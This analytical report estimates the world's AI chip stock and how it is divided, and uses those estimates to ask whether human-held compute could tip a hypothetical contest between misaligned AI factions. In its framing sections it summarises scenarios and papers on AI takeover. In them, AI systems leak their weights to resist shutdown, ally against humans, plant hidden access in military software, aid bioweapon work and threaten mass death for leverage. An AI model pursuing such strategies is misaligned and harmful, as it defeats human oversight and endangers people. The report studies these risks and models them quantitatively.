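# How the World's AI Compute Is Divided, and Whether Human-Held Compute Could Tip a Contest Between AI Factions

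## What the starting balance is and why compute is used to measure it

Compute is the capacity of computer hardware to do the arithmetic that AI systems run on. The starting balance is how this capacity is divided among rival AI systems and the people who still hold some of it when a contest for control begins.

In this hypothetical contest, several highly capable AI systems are misaligned, meaning that each pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their aims conflict, and no system can yet impose its will on the rest. A faction is one such system, or a group of systems or copies, that pursues shared aims against rivals. All of them run on physical chips that need power and belong to somebody, and some of those chips are still controlled by people whom no system has deceived, bought or displaced. If one faction could run on 40 percent of the world's working chips and another on 35 percent,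 the smaller faction could take the lead by gaining the 25 percent left with people.

This report uses the chip fleets of real companies and states, such as Google and China, only to give realistic sizes for a faction's starting strength. It makes no forecast about any developer's systems.

Writers on AI risk call a world with several such powers multipolar. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term for many misaligned systems of comparable capability that compete and coordinate in complicated ways, and treats the outcome as a catastrophe if humans end up with no say, whichever system does best. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) defines it more narrowly, requiring that the systems have different goals, that each holds only part of the power to decide and act, that none can destroy or control another, and that this lasts for a significant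 time. A contest for control does not require the last two conditions, since one faction may well overpower another.

There could be few factions even if an enormous number of AI copies are running. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information people see.

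### The hardware and who rents it out

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights by running data through the model and adjusting them to improve its output. Inference is running the trained model, and every answer, plan or line of code it produces requires more arithmetic. Both jobs run mostly on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A data center is a building or campus that houses many of these chips, along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need.

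Cloud rental is the sale of time on these machines. The customer runs its software on them, and the provider keeps the hardware. Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies, in this report Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips.

Chips are often rented, so a chip's owner and its user are often different companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its announcement *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that OpenAI gets its compute primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A faction that started out on a developer's rented servers would be running on hardware that another company could, at least in principle, switch off.

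Chips also differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one Nvidia H100. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse precision that neural networks tolerate well. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so in Epoch AI's example, a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had roughly 20 million H100e, of which Google had 5 million, or about a quarter.

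### What more chips buy

A trained model is a file, so it can be copied cheaply. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call it a fundamental fact about software-based AI that developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances. A faction could multiply its workforce about as fast as it could move data, but only if it had a chip to run each new copy, and chips have to be manufactured.

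A rough budget shows how the hardware binds. Let C be the operations per second that a faction's chips deliver, and f the fraction of C that it sets aside for training. Let k be the number of operations that one copy needs to produce one token, the word fragment in which language models read and write. If n copies each produce s tokens per second, then

n × s × k ≤ (1 − f) × C

With k and f fixed, a fleet that supports a million copies at 50 tokens per second could instead support half a million at 100. Twice the chips would support a million copies at 100. A faction that trains a stronger successor has to raise f, which leaves fewer copies for other work. The formula leaves out memory and networking, which also limit what a chip can serve. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, measures capacity in practice with its AA-AgentPerf test. The test replays recorded sessions of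 coding agents to find how many agents a machine can serve at once while each still gets its output at a required speed.

Compute also affects how capable each copy is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that AI systems consistently develop more sophisticated capabilities as developers train them with more compute. A faction with more compute can therefore develop more capable AI over time.

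Compute is also a practical place to start because people can count it, while no comparable inventory exists for cunning or persuasiveness. The same work describes computing hardware as a rivalrous physical good, meaning that one party's use of a chip excludes another's. It adds that governments can identify and track this hardware because its supply chains pass through a few bottlenecks.

Wide deployment takes a lot of compute in total, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that no single owner has to hold it, because many individuals can each download and run a model once its developer publishes the weights. Scattered chips can therefore run more copies for a faction even where they would be of little use for training.

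### What a chip count leaves out

The quantity k in the budget above differs from one system to another. A faction whose model does the same work with half the operations gets twice the workforce from the same fleet, and a chip inventory would not show this difference. Hardware also varies in how many agents it can serve. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports AA-AgentPerf results in which Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per GPU and the older H200 served only 1.4. A count in H100e is therefore a simplification even if all the agents are equally capable.

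Weapons and threats are a bigger omission. The most detailed account of a contest between AI factions is a scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, a misaligned American system, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and allies itself with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese system. When the United States shuts it down, Agent-4 releases its weights to the world and offers its services to dozens of governments. Elara-3, an aligned system with most of America's compute, opposes the pair. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get hold of drone and missile systems and plant hidden access in military software, and Agent-4 works with terrorist groups on viruses. The two misaligned systems put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent and would probably lose an all-out war. Yet the settlement gives them three quarters of the resources of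 space, because they can credibly threaten mass death and Elara-3 is far more averse to it than they are.

In that account, compute doesn't predict the outcome of the main bargain well. It predicts the split within the alliance better, where Deep-2 takes 50 percent and Agent-4 takes 25, partly because Deep-2 has more compute and partly because the Chinese leadership trusts it. These outcomes are an author's judgments about what is plausible, so they are evidence of how informed people reason about the problem rather than of what would happen. Kokotajlo, who leads the group's commentary on the piece, thinks the sequence is a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but says similar things often happen in the group's war games.

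Other forms of strength matter partly because a faction can turn them into compute. It can use money to rent servers, or persuade others to host it. In the scenario, more than a dozen nations agree to run Agent-4 on their own machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions another possible route, which is to gain bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. A faction may also lose a data center to force if it cannot protect it. A participant in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* says that AIs begin to hold resources directly, rather than through companies, when they have enough military power on their side to stop anyone else from taking those resources.

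Then there is timing, to which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, give the central place. Their model has a first AI and a second that starts later by a lag LT. Both take equally long to mature. The first then needs an attack time AT to prepare and carry out a strike that would permanently disempower an undefended rival, and the second needs a defense time DT to protect itself. The strike succeeds if

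AT < LT + DT

In the model, if the average lag is 60 days, attack takes 6 days and defense takes 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Computing power matters in the model only through its effect on these times. More chips might shorten attack or defense, but an AI that starts late could still lose before using much of its computing power, even if it has a huge number of chips. The first AI's advantage shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because it has to satisfy a separate inequality for each rival and split its resources among the attacks.

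A chip count is most useful for predicting a long contest, because it measures how much work a faction can keep doing and how fast it can improve. It is much less useful for predicting who would win by surprise in the first week. In AI Futures Project's story, for example, Agent-4 and Deep-2 force the crisis early because they expect Elara-3 to overtake them with America's compute if they wait.

### People as a swing ally

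If factions are close to evenly matched, whoever holds the remaining chips might decide which one wins, and might ask for something in return. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find some hope in this. They argue that small states often exert influence as members of coalitions, and that humanity might do the same even if most superintelligent systems are misaligned. They add that if each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single victor would have only that chance of sharing them, while about 10 percent of a large population of systems would. They grant that humanity could be a civilian casualty of long wars between AIs.

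*Alignment via Competition* makes a more formal argument on the same side. It studies a human user who deals with several differently misaligned AI agents, in a game where the agents commit to their strategies first and the user then responds. Competition among the agents can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would if the user's preferences lie approximately within the convex hull of the agents' preferences, meaning some weighted mixture of what the agents want comes close to what the user wants. This condition gets easier to meet as the agents become more diverse, but it is still demanding in a struggle over control. If every faction is indifferent to human survival, no mixture of their aims gives survival any weight.

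The main case against the swing ally is *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post about artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Its central claim is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other far faster and more precisely than with weak ones. It gives the example of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonize. A clever member of the tribe sounds out both nations, then offers to help one trap the other in return for protection and a share of its prosperity. The offer is sensible, and the chosen nation considers it. But the two nations meet many times between its meetings with the tribe. To score a point in those talks, the chosen nation hints that the tribe dislikes its rival. The rival grows suspicious, works out the scheme, and makes counter-offers that the tribe could not match. The two nations,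 which have been arguing all along over how to divide the territory, settle with each other at the tribe's expense. On this account, AIs could ally against humans without any loyalty to one another, as long as they can communicate with each other better than humans can with them.

Bayesian Investor summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky as arguing that many co-equal AGIs with different goals might cooperate well enough to act as one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that negotiation relies on a balance of power, and that strong imbalances between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker side. A commenter on the tribe post disputes the whole picture and expects partially aligned AIs to gather around humanity and misaligned ones to form a counter-coalition out of necessity, roughly as the Allies and the Axis did.

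The tribe argument seems strong as a prediction of the terms people would get, but weaker as a reason to think their chips wouldn't matter. The tribe lost its land, but the two nations still bargained over it. Human-held chips could likewise shift the balance toward whichever faction seized them or got them in a settlement. Deals between AIs can also break down. AI Futures Project observes that the best policy for both Agent-4 and Deep-2 would be to cooperate until one could seize power alone and then defect, and that only their continued dependence on each other holds the alliance together. An outside offer of compute could end that dependence. It would help people only if the faction that accepted it could commit to keeping its side of the deal, and in the scenario humans fail to get credible commitments because the systems are much smarter than they are.

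### From arguments to quantities

Very little of this writing gives compute figures. Hammond and colleagues sort risks by the agents' incentives, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein convert computing power into time without saying how much computing power anyone has. AI Futures Project gives some shares. In its scenario, the United States offers other nations 15 percent of its AI compute if they accept inspections, and the eventual treaty shuts down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI compute. Intelligence agencies track undeclared chips and hope they have kept them below 5 percent of the total. But it gives no chip count or fleet size for any faction, so a reader cannot tell whether Agent-4's host nations together had enough hardware to make a difference. Epoch AI counts chips and their owners, but not to study a contest between AI factions.

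Joining the two takes five steps.

1. Count the world's AI chips in a common unit. This yields the sold stock, meaning all chips delivered so far, and the smaller operating stock of chips already installed and running.
2. Divide that stock among companies and states. This yields the fleet sizes that stand in for the factions' starting strengths.
3. Determine a given faction's reach, the compute it already runs on or could direct without first winning a contest for it. This yields the outside share, the fraction of operating compute beyond that reach, and within it the human-held compute, which people control and no rival faction does.
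4. Test for tipping, by comparing human-held compute with the tipping share, the smallest fraction of world compute that would reverse which faction is stronger if added to the weaker one. This yields a verdict on whether people could change the outcome.
5. Project the fleets forward as new data centers open. This yields the rate at which the outside share shrinks, and with it a rough idea of how long any human leverage would last.

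## Counting the world's AI chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and most vendors do not disclose exact sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total of 20 million H100e, researchers therefore work backwards from money. For each chip model that a vendor sells in a quarter, they calculate

H100e = (R × m ÷ p) × h

Here R is the vendor's revenue from AI chips, m is the fraction of that revenue from this chip model, p is the model's average price, and h is the number of H100e each chip counts as. The part in brackets is the number of chips. Adding the results for every model, vendor and quarter gives the sold stock.

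### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the total. It reports its AI compute revenue every quarter, and in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 this came to $102.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats 95 to 99 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue as hardware and the rest as software and cloud services. Nvidia does not consistently break its sales down by model, so Epoch AI infers the split from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, Nvidia said that its new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025, well ahead of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

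Prices are less certain, and they strongly affect the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Press and analyst reports put the H100's price between about $20,000 and $40,000, partly because some quote the bare chip and others a share of a complete server.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. (His own figure was 6 million Blackwells, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the two totals differ by only about 2 percent. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*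 (2026), fixing a bug in January pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's apparent figure, and the researchers then raised their assumed prices, which brought it back down. The model's Blackwell figure is about 15 percent too low, and since Blackwell chips are faster than Hopper chips, that error on its own would make the H100e total too low as well.

Counting Google's TPUs takes more estimates, because until 2026 Google kept them all and had no TPU sales to report. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, roughly 65 percent of it from custom AI chips and the rest from networking parts. If Google accounted for about 90 percent of the custom-chip revenue, it spent around $12 billion. To estimate the price per chip, the researchers add up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging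 and assembly, then allow for Broadcom's profit margin of around 60 percent. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. This method gives a median price of $12,000 for the TPUv7.

At that price, $12 billion would buy a million TPUv7s, or 2.3 million H100e. Google mostly bought older models in 2025, though, and the same money buys very different amounts of compute depending on the model:

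| TPU model | Median price | H100e per chip | Chips for $12 billion | H100e for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

A wrong guess about which TPU models Broadcom was making can therefore throw off the compute estimate by a factor of up to three, even if the spending figure is right. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its method for estimating TPU production, mainly to assume a faster switch from one generation to the next. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent and their combined compute by 36 percent.

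The evidence for the remaining vendors varies. AMD said that its AI GPUs brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but it does not regularly report that revenue separately from its ordinary server processors. Amazon announced in February 2026 that over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". The Chinese company Cambricon publishes unit sales in its annual report. Huawei's output is the most disputed. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI favors the higher figure, which it converts to about 530,000 H100e. That is under 3 percent of the world's stock, so even a large error in the Huawei estimate would hardly change the total. It would matter a lot, however, for a faction that ran on Chinese-made chips.

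### The range around each estimate

The researchers use Monte Carlo sampling to show how uncertain these figures are. They give each input a range, draw a random value from each range, calculate the number of chips, and repeat this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90 percent of results form the interval around it. Epoch AI estimates that 681,000 H100s and H200s were sold in the last quarter of 2024, with an interval from 580,000 to 797,000. For the TPU v5e in the same quarter, the estimate is 301,000, with an interval from 184,000 to 443,000. For most intervals in the database, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

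Adding many such estimates together partly cancels their independent errors, but not the errors they share. If the assumed prices for Nvidia's chips were 10 percent too low in every quarter, every Nvidia count would be about 11 percent too high, and the world total would be about 7 percent too high.

An interval also reflects only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon's announcement. A Trainium2 counts as roughly two thirds of an H100, so the correction removed around 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4 percent of the world's stock. The estimate of Amazon's own chip fleet fell by a much larger percentage. The world total is more reliable than the figures for individual vendors, which makes a starting balance harder to estimate because it depends on both.

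### The totals and their dates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It was released on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the total at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from counting one more quarter, since the same analysis puts cumulative sales through September 2025 at about 16 million. More than half of the 20 million reached buyers in 2025.

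The stock has grown a lot since then. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times per year since 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, sales added about 4 million H100e, raising the stock from 16 to 20 million. At that growth rate, the next three quarters would have added about 5, 6.3 and 7.9 million, bringing the stock to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. According to a November release, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in September, the 16 million of September 2025 would have become about 42 million. A total near 40 million is therefore plausible, but it is extrapolated from rounded numbers and is not one of Epoch AI's own totals. A direct estimate for TPUs puts shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

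Most estimates of individual fleets are for the end of 2025. Comparing a fleet with a later world total would understate its share, so both figures need to be from the same date.

### Why sold chips are not yet running

A faction can only run on chips that are installed, connected and powered. Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips, whether or not they are online. Nvidia often sells its GPUs to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers for the final customer. Nvidia may book the revenue when it sells the GPUs, before the data center has received anything. Once the servers arrive, the data center company still has to install them and bring them online. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

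Epoch AI accounts for the delay by assuming that the chips running on a given date are those sold by some earlier date. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. The other 4 to 8 million, or 20 to 40 percent of the total sold, would have been in transit, in storage or in half-finished data centers.

The gap is this large because the stock grows so fast. If it multiplies by g each year and the lag is L years, then

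operating stock ÷ sold stock ≈ g^(−L)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Setting g to 3 gives a ratio of 0.76 for a one-quarter installation delay and 0.58 for a two-quarter delay, roughly consistent with the 16 and 12 million above. The gap would shrink if sales stopped growing, even if installation took just as long.

The one-quarter lag seems the better central assumption for 2025, given CoreWeave's experience, but CoreWeave specializes in this work and other buyers may take longer. Delays could also lengthen if too few data centers are finished. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips, but that he sometimes wondered whether customers could deploy them. He said that Broadcom's forecast accounted for the availability of data center sites.

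Applying the same lag to every vendor is also crude. The TPU figures count chips that Broadcom has produced, including any that Google has yet to install. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s may already have been running, since Amazon described them as fully subscribed. Subtracting a quarter's sales from both fleets could therefore understate Amazon's compute.

Chips that vendors have made but not yet sold are a further reserve, which Epoch AI leaves out of the sold stock. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate study of chip components does adjust for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because a chip uses silicon and memory well before it appears in revenue. Companies generally value inventory at cost rather than at selling price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to make, against a selling price of $30,000 or more. A billion dollars of finished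 B200s in Nvidia's accounts would therefore be about 156,000 chips, roughly five times the number found by dividing by the selling price. Inventories also include parts and unfinished goods, so the true number would be lower. Unsold chips could matter in a contest that lasted for months, but they could not run anything in its first days.

Revenue figures also arrive late. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had begun shipping its next-generation Rubin chips, but that its latest accounts, which ended in July, did not yet include any Rubin sales.

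### What the count leaves out

Some omissions make the total too low and others make it too high.

| Left out | Effect on the total | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups | Too low | Probably under 10 percent of world compute |
| Amazon's Trainium3, launched in December 2025 | Too low | Perhaps 180,000 chips |
| Chips sold before the data begin | Too low | Small |
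| Retired and broken chips | Too high | Under 8 percent at the end of 2025 |

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Little is public about Microsoft's Maia chips. Epoch AI says that both companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon do. Its ceiling of 10 percent is based on fairly shallow research into each company, backed up by an analysis of component supply. The omission may also be growing, since Broadcom's custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were ramping up in the autumn of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The figure for Trainium3 is only rough because it comes from a Morgan Stanley forecast of early 2025.

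The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other vendors. Older chips are so slow by current standards that including them would change the total little. For the same reason, ignoring retirements causes only a limited error. Epoch AI's median estimates total about 0.28 million H100e for chips sold in 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023. Even if owners had scrapped all of these chips by the end of 2025, the total sold would fall by only 8 percent. AI chips probably last three to six years, and many of these are still in use.

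The count also excludes gaming GPUs and other consumer hardware. Smuggling chips into China does not affect the total, because the vendor has already counted them as sales, but it means some chips are listed under the wrong owner.

All of these omissions are smaller than the gap between chips sold and chips in operation. Better data on how long installation takes would therefore improve the estimate of the starting balance more than better data on Microsoft's chips.

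### How an error in the total spreads

Each share is a fleet's size divided by the total, but how an error in the total affects the share depends on where the fleet figure came from.

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That is 8.5 percent of the 20 million H100e sold. It is 10.6 percent of the operating total if that total is 16 million, and 14.2 percent if it is 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also allows for some delay between Nvidia's sales and when OpenAI can use the chips.

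Other fleets are estimated as shares of a total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip owners divides Nvidia's chips among the largest buyers mainly by their shares of Nvidia's revenue. If the Nvidia count is wrong, the buyer's fleet and the world total are both wrong in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in the buyer's share of the world total. Less of it cancels in comparisons between owners of different hardware. Suppose two companies each appear to have 3 million H100e out of 20 million, one entirely in Nvidia chips and the other entirely in TPUs, and Nvidia chips make up 12 million of the total. If the true Nvidia count is 10 percent lower, the world has 18.8 million H100e. The TPU owner then has 16 percent of the total and the Nvidia owner has 14.4 percent, rather than 15 percent each.

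Errors in the estimated total affect the figure for human-held compute most, because that figure is partly what remains after subtracting the factions' fleets. Suppose two factions together run on 8 million H100e, a number known from power records. If the world's operating stock is 16 million, 8 million lies outside both factions, or half of the total. If the stock is 12 million, only 4 million does, or a third. Reducing the total by a quarter therefore halves the remainder. The ratio between the two factions is the same in both cases, so an analyst could be right about which faction is ahead and still badly misjudge whether people hold enough compute to change that.

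### Counting data centers one by one

The other way to count chips is to find the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate the compute and power of individual sites and to follow their construction. As of its September 16, 2026 update, it covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, so these sites average about half a percent of the world's total each.

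This method does not depend on chip prices or on when a vendor books its revenue. Unlike sales figures, it can show which halls are operating and where they are. Individual estimates are still rough. Epoch AI's 80 percent intervals for its data center figures generally extend a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

A list of sites can establish a minimum for the world total, but it can't independently check that total, because a coverage figure such as 44 percent already requires an estimate of the whole. Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Epoch AI put two large Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at about a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To estimate Amazon's full stock, it assumed that these campuses held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2s used by Anthropic, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2s.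 The result was 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million, while Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million. The count of the two campuses was compatible with Amazon's figure, so the error most likely came from the guess about how much compute lay elsewhere.

The list leaves out 56 percent of world compute. Its 86 sites may not be typical of the rest, since large campuses are easier to spot from above than a few racks in a shared building, so their mix of owners is a poor guide to who holds the remainder.

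## Choosing the unit: peak speed, power or the number of AI agents that can run

A fleet's share of world compute depends on what the unit measures. The H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, by which one GB300, a leading chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals about 2.5 H100s. For hosting long-running AI agents, it equals about 25, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Switching from peak speed to agent capacity therefore cuts an H100 fleet's measured strength relative to a GB300 fleet by nine tenths.

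### Why agents need more than arithmetic

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. In the second, called decoding, they produce the output one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long each stage takes on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. For each stage, it calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move data out of memory, then uses the longer time. It finds that arithmetic limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, limits decoding.

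Decoding is slow because for each new token the rack has to read all the weights, about 500 gigabytes (GB), plus the stored context of every agent it is serving. One reading of the weights serves all the agents at once, so the amount of weight data read per agent falls as more agents share the rack, but each agent's context still has to be read separately. Training is more like prefill because the chips process long stretches of text in parallel. Peak 8-bit speed is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a fleet can train a model, provided the links between its chips are good enough for them to work on one job.

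Memory size also limits how many agents can run. Epoch AI's figures imply that Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes for each token of context, or 9 GB for an agent with 262,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and works in groups of eight linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Once the model's weights are loaded, eight H100s have 140 GB left, enough for about 15 such agents, or two per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, enough for the weights and about 2,200 agents, or 30 per chip. Each GB300 holds about 15 times as many agents as an H100 with only 3.6 times the memory, because the rack spreads one copy of the weights over 72 chips instead of eight.

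Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, an even coarser format that works for many models. The H100 cannot, and a unit based on 8-bit speed does not count this advantage.

Links between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis measurement of Nvidia's B200 running DeepSeek R1, in which each chip produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. But the advantage depends on the job. Benchmark results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* work out to 7,323 tokens per second per chip for the same model on eight B200s and 6,752 on a 72-chip GB200 rack. NVIDIA's table reports total throughput and lists no minimum speed for each user, so the extra links probably help most when every user needs fast output.

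The gap between chip generations is also smaller with small models. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* lists 65,770 tokens per second for eight B200s running Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, and 31,383 for eight H200s. The B200s are about twice as fast, close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds. Old chips would be at much less of a disadvantage if a faction could do useful work with small models and short contexts.

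### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a unit meant for this kind of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents it as a way to compare chips on more than arithmetic speed. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the assumed workload comes with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision formats.

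On this index, a GB300 scores about eight times as high as an H200. An H200 scores about three times as high as an H100, if the two published ratios are consistent. The H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Epoch AI combines the two chips in its sales data, so a fleet known only as a number of "H100/H200" chips has a well-defined size in H100e, but its capacity to run agents is uncertain by a factor of about three.

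Other measurements put the GB300 much further ahead. In the AA-AgentPerf results, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200. Nvidia claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on the same benchmark. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı* reports that the company also claims 80 times the throughput per megawatt of its Hopper generation on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Nvidia has an interest in large ratios and can pick the settings that produce them. Benchmarks that require every agent to get its output quickly can also raise the ratio, because an older chip may be able to comply only by serving very few agents. The index's factor of eight looks cautious for large models.

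The index leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a particular model runs on it. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the modeled throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the shares would stay the same, but software varies a lot between vendors. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on one model between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program. A faction that was good at writing such software could multiply the output of chips whose software had been neglected, without acquiring any more chips.

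Counting total memory bandwidth would be simpler, but it would miscount some chip designs. *The Case for More Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips would count as zero because they have no separate high-bandwidth memory, yet their on-chip memory moves data at 150 terabytes per second. A B200's memory moves 8 terabytes per second.

### How the choice of unit moves the shares

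Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold, comparing the second quarter of 2025 with the second quarter of 2026.

| | Peak 8-bit compute | Agentic inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the year | 2.6 times | 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) |
| Blackwell chips' share, mid-2026 | 50% | 73% |
| All other chips' share, mid-2026 | 50% | 27% |

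The 90 percent range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind vendors shipped, but not possible errors in how the index compares chips. Epoch AI had estimated earlier, in May 2026, that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4 times per year, using a different model of inference and a fixed AI model. The figure of 4.6 therefore depends partly on the method and the period.

Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14 percent of agentic capacity in mid-2026. The remaining 13 percent came from every other chip in the count, including Nvidia's Hoppers, Amazon's Trainiums, AMD's GPUs, Huawei's Ascends and Google's older TPUs.

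These shares allow a rough conversion from peak compute to agentic capacity. One percent of the world's peak compute provides about 1.5 percent of its agentic capacity (73 ÷ 50) if the chips are Blackwells, and about 0.5 percent if they are an average mix of other chips. Suppose, as in the opening example, that one faction holds 40 percent of peak compute, a second holds 35 percent and people hold 25 percent. Suppose also that all of the first faction's compute is in Blackwells, along with 10 of the second's 35 points, and that people have no Blackwells. The first faction then has 58 percent of agentic capacity, the second 28 percent and people 14 percent. If people backed the second faction, the two would together hold 60 percent of peak compute but would still trail the first in agentic capacity, by 42 percent to 58.

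Holders of old chips therefore lose the most from counting agents instead of peak speed, and people left with hardware that the factions did not want might be in this position. Export-limited chips can gain from the change. To comply with US rules, Nvidia cut the peak 8-bit speed of the H20, which it designed for China, to about 15 percent of an H100's, but gave it 96 GB of memory and more bandwidth than the H100. On the memory calculation above, an H20 has room for three or four agents, while an H100 has room for two. The H20's slow arithmetic would slow prefill, so its real advantage is smaller. A fleet of H20s could still run far more agents than its H100e count suggests, though it could not match Blackwell racks.

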